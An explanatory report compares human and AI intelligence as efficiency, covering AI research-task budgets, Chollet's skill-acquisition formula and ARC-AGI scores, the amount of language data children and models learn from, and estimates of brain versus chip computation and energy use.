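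When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the budget to anything from 10 to 40 hours, Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 times as efficient as the experts. They saw no clear sign that a longer budget would put people ahead, as it did on RE-Bench. On four tasks where they plotted scores against money, Opus 5.5 consistently did better at lower cost, so the expenditure horizon is undefined within the budgets tested.

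Agents therefore used to lead only on short budgets and now lead on every budget tested, at least on this kind of work. Opus 5.5 might still not beat people at the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants have already found the easy improvements, whereas TasteVal's tasks were new and a submission usually took less than ten minutes to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely checked.

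### What TasteVal's budget leaves out

The 40 hours cover running and scoring the experiments, but not the thinking done by the model or the experts. A model can generate any amount of text between experiments, as long as it finishes within 120 hours. The figure of 2.3 therefore describes how well Opus 5.5 uses experiments, and it could be high because the model thinks well or because it thinks a lot.

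Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 with four different amounts of reasoning, and its efficiency rose with each increase. In the most extreme version, they required the model to generate 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. This made it about 1.4 times as efficient as its usual maximum setting, for 53% more money, though the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes the possibility of no gain. The extra thinking changed how the model worked. It often wrote down predictions before an experiment and decided in advance which results would make it stop.

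A model can replace some experiments with thought, and a budget that counts only experiments leaves out the computation used for that thought. By this measure, Opus 5.0 became more efficient when it used more computation in total. That is reasonable for a laboratory short of chips for experiments, but it measures efficiency-based intelligence only if the resource in question is experimental compute alone.

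Unlike chip time, the dollar cost of an attempt includes the model's thinking. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, the model's own thinking and the other AI agents involved, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. The model's lead is much larger in dollars than in chip time, so leaving out its thinking doesn't explain why it beat the experts. But dollars don't measure operations or energy, so the result doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 used more or less energy than an expert's brain. Neither budget separately counts the compute used to train the model or the years spent training the expert.

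Other experiments measure only human time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 as an assistant. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. An employer who pays by the hour would care about that speed-up regardless of how much computation each assistant used.

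## Efficiency in learning from limited experience

METR's pilot fixed the hours people could work, and TasteVal fixed chip time. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) instead counts the information a system has about a task, both what it knew at the start and what it learned through practice. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns that information into new skills.

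Chollet's reason is that developers can make a system good at almost any one task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, without making it better at learning other tasks. Chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because the person had to learn chess with abilities that also serve for other things. A chess program may be unable to learn anything else, and Chollet credits the intelligence behind it to the programmers.

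### The parts of Chollet's definition

The definition applies only to a chosen scope of tasks. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all minds on one absolute scale, and thinks AI researchers should use the tasks that matter to people. The score on each task then depends on three quantities:

- Generalization difficulty is how much the task demands beyond what worked in training.
- Priors are the relevant information the learner has before training.
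- Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training.

To put these in symbols, let S be the shortest program that solves the task well enough, and let S_train be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. L is the learner before training, and L_t is the learner when it receives data d_t at step t. K is Kolmogorov complexity, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, and K(S | L) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given L. Then

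GD = K(S | S_train, L) ÷ K(S),

P = [K(S) − K(S | L)] ÷ K(S), and

E = Σ [K(S | L_t) − K(S | L_t, d_t)] ÷ K(S),

where GD is generalization difficulty, P is priors and E is experience, added up over all training steps. The learner's intelligence is

I = average over tasks of { ω × θ × Σ [Pr(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)] }.

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, ω is the value of reaching it, and Pr(C) is the probability of a course of training C. The inner sum covers only the courses of training that bring the learner to the required skill, so a learner that often fails gets a lower score. As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate the score exactly.

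Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with a learner that sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". A very short rule, that positive numbers are true, fits both points but fails on the next one, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet points out that the simplest program for past data may leave out something the learner will need later, whereas Legg and Hutter reward agents for preferring the simplest explanation.

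Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a learner uses information and leaves out compute, so a learner that spends a year processing ten examples scores the same as one that learns the same skill from them in a second. Chollet lists other quantities that researchers could include: the computation used in learning, the computation used in applying the skill, time, energy, and the risks a learner runs while it gathers experience. He left them out because he thought that a focus on information would do the most for AI research at the time. He also notes that a learner that needs less experience often saves energy and avoids danger.

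### Ten examples against ten thousand

Suppose two systems learn to recognise poisonous mushrooms equally well, one from 10 examples and the other from 10,000. But the first system's designers had already given it 90% of the information in the shortest solution, while the second started with 10%.

For the prepared learner, P is 0.9. If each of its ten examples supplies another 1% of the solution, E is 0.1. Generalization difficulty (GD) can't be more than the share of the solution a learner lacks at the start, which is 0.1 for the prepared learner and 0.9 for the blank one. Suppose GD is half of that share for both learners. Built-in knowledge then lowers the score both by raising P and by reducing GD.

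The blank learner's experience depends on what its 10,000 examples contain. If most are noise, they might offer only twice as much information as the learner absorbs, which makes E 1.8. If each example offers 1% of the solution, as the prepared learner's examples do, E is about 100 and the blank learner has missed nearly all the information.

| Learner | P | E | GD | GD ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
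| Prepared, 10 examples | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Blank, 10,000 mostly useless examples | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Blank, 10,000 informative examples | 0.1 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.0045 |

If the examples are useless, the blank learner is nearly five times as intelligent as the prepared one, even though it needed a thousand times as many of them. If they are informative, the prepared learner is about eleven times as intelligent as the blank one. The result therefore depends on how informative the examples are as well as how many each learner needs. Nobody can measure P this precisely in a real system, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill.

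### From grid puzzles to unfamiliar games

Chollet turned the idea into a test, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle limits experience by showing only about three pairs of small coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that changes one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. To keep test-takers' priors similar, the puzzles avoid language and rely on what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the basic assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to be born with. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

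The puzzles were much harder for machines. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20%, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025, and that year's winning team scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25%.

Some of this progress may reflect extensive training rather than efficient learning, as Chollet warned. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contests, says it suspects this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. One sign is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, matched the puzzles' number codes to the right colours, though the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC-AGI.

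The current version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, and the number of actions serves as the measure of experience. The score for a level is

(h ÷ a)²,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An AI can earn slightly more than full marks on a level, but not on a whole game, and later levels count for more than early ones. To save money, testers stop an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions, when it could earn only about 4% for the level anyway.

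Only moves in the game count as actions, and the AI can reason for any length of time between them. It can therefore replace exploration with reasoning, much as TasteVal's models replaced experiments with reasoning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows the cost of this reasoning separately by plotting each score against the money spent on the run.

To set the human baseline, the foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it, so people who didn't finish have no effect on it. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%, since as many as eight of the ten may have failed to complete a game.

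### The scores of late 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The foundation published the most detail about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. In its best-performing setup, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had expected before launch that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems that could finish the games.

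Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. The foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. OpenAI's version also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
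| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra did far better with OpenAI's harness and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. In July, OpenAI had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8% used results from different harnesses. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2's 100% also came from a harness like OpenAI's.

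The foundation prefers its standard harness for comparing companies' models, and thinks a future AGI should succeed with it. OpenAI's harness seems fairer for comparisons with people, since human players don't forget their reasoning after every move. A system that does forget has to work things out again, so learning efficiency depends on both the model and its memory.

Astra's lead also disappears if the budget is measured in money. Its best run cost $18,817 for the 55 games in that test set, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Much cheaper systems can do fairly well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that used a compressed open model and scored 75.56% in nine hours on a single workstation chip.

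None of these results measures the models' priors. Under Chollet's formula, whatever Astra learned in training counts as prior knowledge when it starts a new game. To limit how much that knowledge helps, the foundation makes the private games unlike both the public ones and existing video games. This is sensible, but it doesn't show whether Astra is closer to the prepared learner or the blank one. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

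A researcher can control priors more tightly by training a model from scratch. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model this way on only about a thousand ARC puzzles. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 98.5% and 95.8% for GPT-6.2. The models differ greatly in size, so prior training can't explain the whole gap. But Vakde has good reason to say that ARC is still far from solved for systems that start with so little data.

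### A child's words and a model's text

The gap between prepared and blank learners is much larger in language. Estimates of how much speech children hear range from about 2 million to 7 million words a year. At 5 million a year, a ten-year-old has heard about 50 million. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, which is 4,500 times as many as the child has heard. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is over 200,000 times as many words as the child has heard.

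Language models may be able to learn a language from much less text than they are usually trained on. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, about what a child might hear by early adolescence. The first year's winners did better on the contest's tests of grammar and language understanding than some models trained on trillions of words. These tests cover only a small part of what large models can do, and a model can't learn facts that its 100 million words leave out.

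Contestants could train a model on the same words many times. After the 2024 contest, the organisers found that entries with more training compute tended to score higher, even though everyone had the same data limit. They later restricted the number of passes through the data. Compute can partly replace data, so if we measure efficiency only by the amount of data used, we will mistake the effect of extra compute for better learning.

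Children learn from more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has calculated that by the age of four, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as the training text of a large language model. But most of those bytes repeat what the child has just seen, and Chollet's measure counts only information that is new to the learner and relevant to the task. Children born blind also learn to speak. Sight surely helps children learn what words refer to, but it can't explain most of the difference in how many words children and models need.

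### What a child inherits

A more serious objection is that evolution prepared the child. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a language model usually starts training with random parameters. On this view, the child resembles the prepared learner, and counting only the words the child hears biases the comparison against the model.

Cannell answered this objection by arguing that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can store at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Chollet adds that evolution can record only facts that affect survival and stay true for a very long time, so he expects most innate human knowledge to be ancient and shared by many species.

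This reply rules out one version of the objection, since a child can't inherit anything like a trained model's parameters. But it doesn't show that the child's priors are small. P is the share of the shortest solution that the learner already has. Nobody knows how long the shortest program that talks like a child is, but it might be far smaller than GPT-3. If it took up 100 megabytes, all of it would fit in a genome.

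The kind of information the child inherits also matters. Chollet says that a test should adjust for innate knowledge of the world but not for innate ways of learning, because those are part of the intelligence the test is meant to measure. If evolution mainly gave children a good method of learning, they deserve full credit for needing few words. His formula doesn't cleanly separate knowledge from ways of learning, because it calculates P from the whole initial system, including its method of learning.

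Chollet's formula doesn't count evolution's trials as part of the child's experience, because P depends on what the learner knows at the start and not on how it came to know it. Anyone who counted the lives of the child's ancestors as part of its experience would also have to count, for the model, its designers' work and the lives of the people who wrote its training text and of their ancestors.

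### Chen's objections

Chen objects that learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning, and gives the example of two students who don't learn at a constant rate and whose learning curves cross. Chollet's formula doesn't need this assumption because it compares learners at a fixed level of skill, though which student ranks higher can depend on the level chosen.

Chen also says that the definition assumes unlimited prior knowledge, data, computing power and time. As an objection to Chollet, this is right about computing power and time, which his main formula does not account for, but wrong about prior knowledge and data. Chollet divides by priors and experience because unlimited amounts of either would make skill meaningless as a sign of intelligence.

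Chen also argues that the definition would rank people far below AI systems, because AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. This confuses speed with efficiency in Chollet's sense, which does not depend on how quickly a system reads its data.

His best counterexample is childhood. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so if intelligence is learning efficiency, it should decline as people grow up. Chollet's formula makes the decline steeper, because it counts an adult's knowledge as priors. An adult who picks up a card game quickly by drawing on similar games would score lower than a child who learned it equally fast without that help. Chollet could answer that psychologists have long distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. Chollet's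 definition fits only fluid intelligence. He doesn't claim it is the one true definition, but people usually mean something broader when they call an adult intelligent.

### Structure held and structure gained

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, makes room for both by separating what a system has learned from how efficiently it learns. Useful structure, C, is the information inside a system that helps it predict or control the things that matter for its goals. Acquisition efficiency is

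ΔC ÷ W,

where ΔC is the useful structure gained during a period of learning and W is the energy lost as heat. A third quantity, adaptive reach, is how often the system succeeds across a range of environments.

In Djordjevic's toy example, three agents each train for eight rounds. Each round, an agent sees two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. The rule learner keeps only the relevant bit, the lookup table stores every combination, and the noise memoriser keeps only the irrelevant bit. One unit of energy is the theoretical minimum needed to erase a bit.

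| Agent | Useful bits | Energy units | Useful bits per unit | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 1.00 |
| Lookup table | 1 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.54 |
| Noise memoriser | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The rule learner and the lookup table both make no mistakes in training, but the table does much worse in environments with different irrelevant details. The energy figures are based on the assumption that the table erases three bits per round and the other agents erase two, so the difference in efficiency is an illustration, not a measurement.

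Once training ends, the three agents gain no more structure, so their acquisition efficiency is zero, but the rule learner still succeeds everywhere. Djordjevic concludes that a model that no longer learns has zero acquisition efficiency but not zero intelligence. Chollet would call such a model a skill program, a product of intelligence that isn't itself intelligent.

The ordinary use of the word "intelligence" fits Djordjevic's view better on this point. Henry Molaison, an American patient, lost the ability to form most kinds of new lasting memory after brain surgery in 1953, but he still scored above average on IQ tests. Few people would say he had lost his intelligence, though he had lost much of his ability to learn.

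Current AI models are also harder to classify than the toy agents. Frieder's system trained no parameters on the test games, but its agents kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out, and consulted them as they played. The system therefore gained useful structure in every game, but only if the files count as part of it.

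## Counting the resources of brains and machines

Comparing the resources of a brain and a machine requires choosing a unit and deciding what to include. The usual units are operations, energy, time, memory and money, and each misses something important about a brain or a computer. If an agent's files count as part of the agent, its resources also include the computer that stores and rereads them.

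### From synapses to operations

Chip makers publish how many operations their chips can perform each second, but a brain comes with no such figure. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP per second (FLOP/s) would be enough for a computer to do any mental task that a brain can do, given the right software. His main method starts from how neurons signal. A neuron fires a brief electrical pulse (a spike), which travels to its synapses and raises or lowers the voltage of the cells on the other side. The estimate is

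FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates assumed averages that high. Carlsmith chose much lower rates because spikes take energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The low figure of one FLOP per spike assumes that a spike only adds the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one addition. The high figure allows for complications, such as how a spike's effect changes over some 20 milliseconds.

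Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. Later work hasn't narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10^15, while Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, takes 10^16 as the middle of a range from 10^15 to 10^17. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, arrive at 6 × 10^18 from a theory that neurons work together in spheres. Cannell's ranking by training compute puts the human total at 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 10^16 FLOP/s. Using the ends of Carlsmith's range instead would move that total down to about 10^22 or up to about 10^26. GPT-3 had passed the lower figure by 2020.

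Carlsmith asks how much computation would be enough to match a brain, not how many FLOP a brain performs. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You can work out a number of bricks that would be enough, though a better design might need fewer. But it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to, unless you say what you want to know.

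### Whether a synapse performs FLOP

A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which is about a contest to check some of Cannell's claims, calls FLOP and synaptic operations "fundamentally incomparable". A computer capable of a million FLOP per second can add or multiply any million pairs of numbers in one second, but a brain can't do anything like this. Winchell (2025), in *Can machines think efficiently?*, imagines a person who takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764. If that person's brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it would perform 3 × 10^16 FLOP for this one addition.

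AI chips use most of their arithmetic to run artificial neural networks, and a brain is already a network, so it seems fairer to compare the work the two networks do than their speed at arithmetic. But this comparison works only if a connection in an artificial network does roughly what a synapse does. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*. An artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total, whereas a real neuron's branches can process inputs in many places at once, and its synapses change in strength within tens of milliseconds. Chiel and colleagues think the brain's true efficiency may remain unknown until someone defines a biological unit, which they call a "BioFlop".

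Some of this biology may not matter. Carlsmith notes that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, and a simple formula might predict those signals well. Nobody has settled the question by building a working copy of a brain. Biologists mapped the connections between a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

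### Energy

Energy can be measured in joules in both brains and chips, so comparing energy use avoids this dispute. Comparing operations per joule does not, because it requires a count of the brain's operations. The human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. If it performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs 10^15 ÷ 20 = 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The table compares this with Sharma's figures for machines.

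| System | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| El Capitan, a supercomputer, with 64-bit numbers | 5.9 × 10^10 |
| Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^11 |
| Typical AI work in 2026, including losses | 10^12 |
| Nvidia B200 chip, 16-bit numbers, peak | 4 × 10^12 |
| Nvidia R200 chip (2026), 4-bit numbers, peak | 2.5 × 10^13 |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 |
| Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 |

By Carlsmith's preferred estimate, the brain is 50 times as efficient as AI hardware in ordinary use and twice as efficient as the R200 at its peak. By his lowest estimate, it is half as efficient as AI hardware in ordinary use. So the common claim that brains get far more computation from each joule than machines do depends on an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

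The machines' figures aren't fully comparable with each other either. Adding two 4-bit numbers and adding two 64-bit numbers each count as one operation, although the second handles far more information. Synapses seem closer to the 4-bit case, since one study found that they store at least 4.7 bits each. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) counts one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse, which gives the brain between 3.5 × 10^12 and 3.5 × 10^13 operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey fall below the lower figure, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it.

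### Time, memory and money

Time is the easiest resource to measure, and often the one that matters most to people waiting for an answer. But it is a poor measure of how much work a machine is doing, because an hour of machine time can involve one chip or a hundred thousand. An hour of a person's thought always uses one brain and about 72,000 joules. Counting operations also doesn't show how slow neurons are. They fire at most about 1,000 times a second, whereas a chip goes through about a billion cycles in that time.

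A brain is slow but has a large memory. At 4.7 bits per synapse, it would hold between 59 and 590 terabytes, which is 200 to 2,000 times as much as the largest chip in Olin-Ammentorp's survey. Cannell estimated that one graphics chip of 2021 could perform enough operations to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A thousand chips combined for their memory would have enough computing power to run a thousand copies of the network. Memory has also grown more slowly than processing power. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) reports that a leading supercomputer of 2024 had about 42,400 times the processing power of one from 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

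Memory and operations can partly replace each other. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strength of every synapse, so his program recalculated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Judged by its operation count, that program would seem to do more thinking than one that did the same job with more memory.

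Moving data also takes energy. A chip that runs a language model must load the model's parameters from memory for every step, and it saves energy by serving many users with each load. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

E(b) = (mb + k) ÷ b,

where b is the number of requests handled together, k is the energy for loading the parameters, and m is the extra energy for each request. If k is 10 joules and m is 0.1, a single user's token takes 10.1 joules, but with 100 users each token takes only 0.2. A brain keeps its memories in the synapses that do the work, so it is efficient with only one train of thought.

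All these resources can be compared in money, but the comparison then depends on their prices. A brain uses 0.02 kilowatt-hours in an hour. A machine that needed a thousand times as much would use 20 kilowatt-hours, which costs $2 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is less than an hour's wage in any rich country, so an employer might prefer the machine even though it uses far more energy. However, the wage doesn't measure the brain's work, because it also has to cover the worker's living costs, such as rent.

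### What belongs in the budget

*Quote of the day by Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents the remark by OpenAI's chief executive that "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human" as a defence of the energy used to train AI. Altman has a point, because it is unfair to compare the energy used in a model's whole training with the energy a person uses in a few minutes of thought, though it would be just as unfair to compare a model's single answer with a person's whole childhood. A fair comparison includes the same kinds of energy use on both sides, but it is hard to decide which uses are of the same kind.

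The body supports the brain much as a cooling system supports a computer. A human body uses about 100 watts, including the brain's 20, and part of the rest feeds and cools the brain. According to Sharma, a data centre typically uses 1.2 to 1.5 times as much electricity as its computers do. Counting the whole body and the whole data centre would therefore multiply the person's figure by five and the machine's by at most 1.5. This is a little unfair to the person, because the body does much besides supporting the brain.

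Childhood and training match less well. Both use a lot of energy once and make later work possible. Schooling also uses a share of the teachers' energy, just as training includes the engineers' work. But developers train a model only so that people can use it, while parents don't raise children to get reports written, and children would need to eat even if machines wrote every report. Someone deciding whether to train another model should therefore count the training energy, but should count the energy of childhood only if the decision affects how many children people have. Someone who has a question today, and could ask either a colleague or a finished model, can ignore the energy of both childhood and training because it has already been used.

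A developer's failed training runs help it find a good design, but nobody has to repeat them to use the design again. They count toward the resources needed to invent a model, but not toward those needed to train a second one like it. Their closest human counterpart is evolution, so a fair comparison includes both or neither. It is harder to decide how to count the people whose text a model learned from. Their lives took an enormous amount of energy, but they would have lived and written anyway, and human readers learn from the same text. There is no obvious rule for dividing the energy an author used over a lifetime among all the readers and models that learned from that author's writing.

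Tools can lower the total energy a task takes as well as raise it. A person who takes 30 seconds over Winchell's sum uses about 600 joules of brain energy. With a pocket calculator, the same person might need five seconds, or 100 joules, plus a tiny amount for the calculator. In Winchell's example, a language model also passes the sum to a separate program. A test that allows tools should count the energy they use for both the person and the model.

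### One summary, counted two ways

Suppose a person and a language model produce equally good 600-word summaries. People talk at about 200 words per minute, so the person dictates the summary in three minutes. At the brain's 20 watts, that takes 3,600 joules, or 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp makes the same calculation and finds that the language models tested used clearly less energy per word on current Nvidia chips. If this model uses 1 joule per word, or 600 joules in total, it is six times as efficient as the person, counting only the energy used for thinking.

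The energy used for a task can also include a share of the energy spent on upbringing or training. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life, at 100 watts for the whole body, use the same energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters, about 7.9 × 10^10 joules. If the person then works for 80,000 hours, they can do 1.6 million three-minute tasks, and each task's share of the upbringing is about 49,300 joules. The model's share per task depends on how much people use it.

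| What counts | Person | Model that writes 1 million summaries | Model that writes 1 billion summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | 3,600 J | 600 J | 600 J |
| Thinking and a share of upbringing or training | 52,900 J | 79,500 J | 680 J |

The ranking reverses only for the model that few people use. The two methods' totals are equal at about 1.5 million summaries. The calculation is slightly unfair to the person, because it uses 20 watts for the thinking and 100 for the upbringing. With 20 watts for both, the person's total falls to 13,500 joules, and the totals are equal at about 6 million summaries.

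Larger models must be used more to make up for the energy their training takes. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, a training run of 10^26 operations, which Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, would take 10^14 joules, as much as raising nearly 1,300 people. If each summary still took 600 joules, such a model would have to write about 1.9 billion summaries to match the person's energy efficiency, training included. A model with hundreds of millions of users could write that many in months, so training energy seldom changes the ranking for the most popular models. It matters far more for a specialised model that a few laboratories use, or one that its developer replaces after a few weeks.

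### Two proposals for keeping accounts

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose rules for reporting such figures. They use two measures. One is the amount of new information about the structure of its environment that an agent stores per joule. The other is how much control its actions give it over what it will observe later, also in bits per joule. For either measure, researchers should state:

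- which uses of energy they include, from the chip alone to the whole building;
- whether they count all the energy or only the extra energy above an idle baseline;
- how long the test lasts, how fast the system works and what they reset between rounds;
- how finely they measure, and how they estimate the number of bits.

When it isn't clear what to include, Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting the total at the widest practical boundary, then listing training, thinking, sensing, movement and idle power separately. Manufacturing and recycling are optional. This seems better than arguing over the one correct boundary, because readers can leave out whatever doesn't matter for their decision. In the summary example, the extra energy is less than the total of 3,600 joules, because a brain uses power even when its owner is daydreaming.

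They also prove that a badly chosen boundary can make efficiency meaningless. Suppose an agent starts with a blank memory of n bits, all set to 0. It copies n bits from its environment by flipping each memory bit whose counterpart is 1. This step can be undone exactly, so in principle it can release as little heat as one likes if the agent works slowly enough. The agent then gains n bits for almost no energy, and its bits per joule can be arbitrarily high. This figure leaves out the energy needed to prepare the blank memory, because that happened outside the boundary.

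Takahashi and Hayashi's worked example compares two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model took about 4.4 × 10^9 joules more to train. It encodes text in 2.98 bits per token, compared with 3.44 for the smaller model, which saves 4.5 × 10^8 bits over a billion tokens, or about 0.1 bits per extra joule. On ten billion tokens, the same models would score 1 bit per joule, so the figure is meaningful only when compared with another for the same length of text. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge this by describing their numbers as relative to a benchmark.

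Winchell proposes a simpler approach, a Turing test that also measures energy use. An interrogator questions two hidden players and must work out which one is falsely claiming to be the truthful player. The interrogator also learns how much energy each answer took, as measured by an imaginary device, the "psychoergometer". This would include the energy needed to maintain the knowledge behind the answer. Winchell says such a device is impossible in practice and suggests measuring only part of the energy instead.

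To pass this test, a machine would have to use about as much energy as a human, so the test doesn't really measure efficiency. If a machine answered as well as a person with a hundredth of the energy, the low reading would identify it as a machine just as surely as a high one. Winchell more usefully suggests ranking people, calculators and language models by the energy they need for a given set of questions, which compares their efficiency at equal results.

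### Landauer's limit

Landauer's principle, the basis of Perrier's bound, sets a minimum for the heat released when a computer erases a bit. Erasing means setting the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. This reduces two possible states to one, so the memory loses disorder, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much, in the form of heat. Physics Today's *Nanoscale magnet tests the Landauer limit* (2016) reports that one team reached this limit in the laboratory in 2012 and another confirmed the principle with tiny magnets in 2016. The usual formula for the limit assumes that both states are equally likely and that the heat goes into surroundings at a single temperature. The mathematician and physicist David Wolpert explains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) that different formulas apply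 under other conditions.

Erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a 20-watt brain could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If it performs 10^15 operations per second, it has enough energy to erase about seven million bits per operation.

That looks like enormous waste, but Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for its size. Yudkowsky had put the gap at about a million. The answer affects how much better than brains future hardware could become. Cannell's case has three main parts:

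1. A computer needs reliable bits. At the bare limit, noise flips a bit about half the time, and he calculates that a very reliable bit takes about 50 times as much energy.
2. Signals have to travel. Ordinary wires and nerve fibres lose energy along their whole length, and both brains and chips consist mostly of wiring.
3. A synapse works with continuous quantities. To multiply as precisely as an 8-bit digital circuit, it needs about 100,000 charged particles, because with fewer the noise would drown the signal.

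He adds that brains are slow because working faster takes more energy. A brain running a thousand times faster would give off about 10,000 watts of heat.

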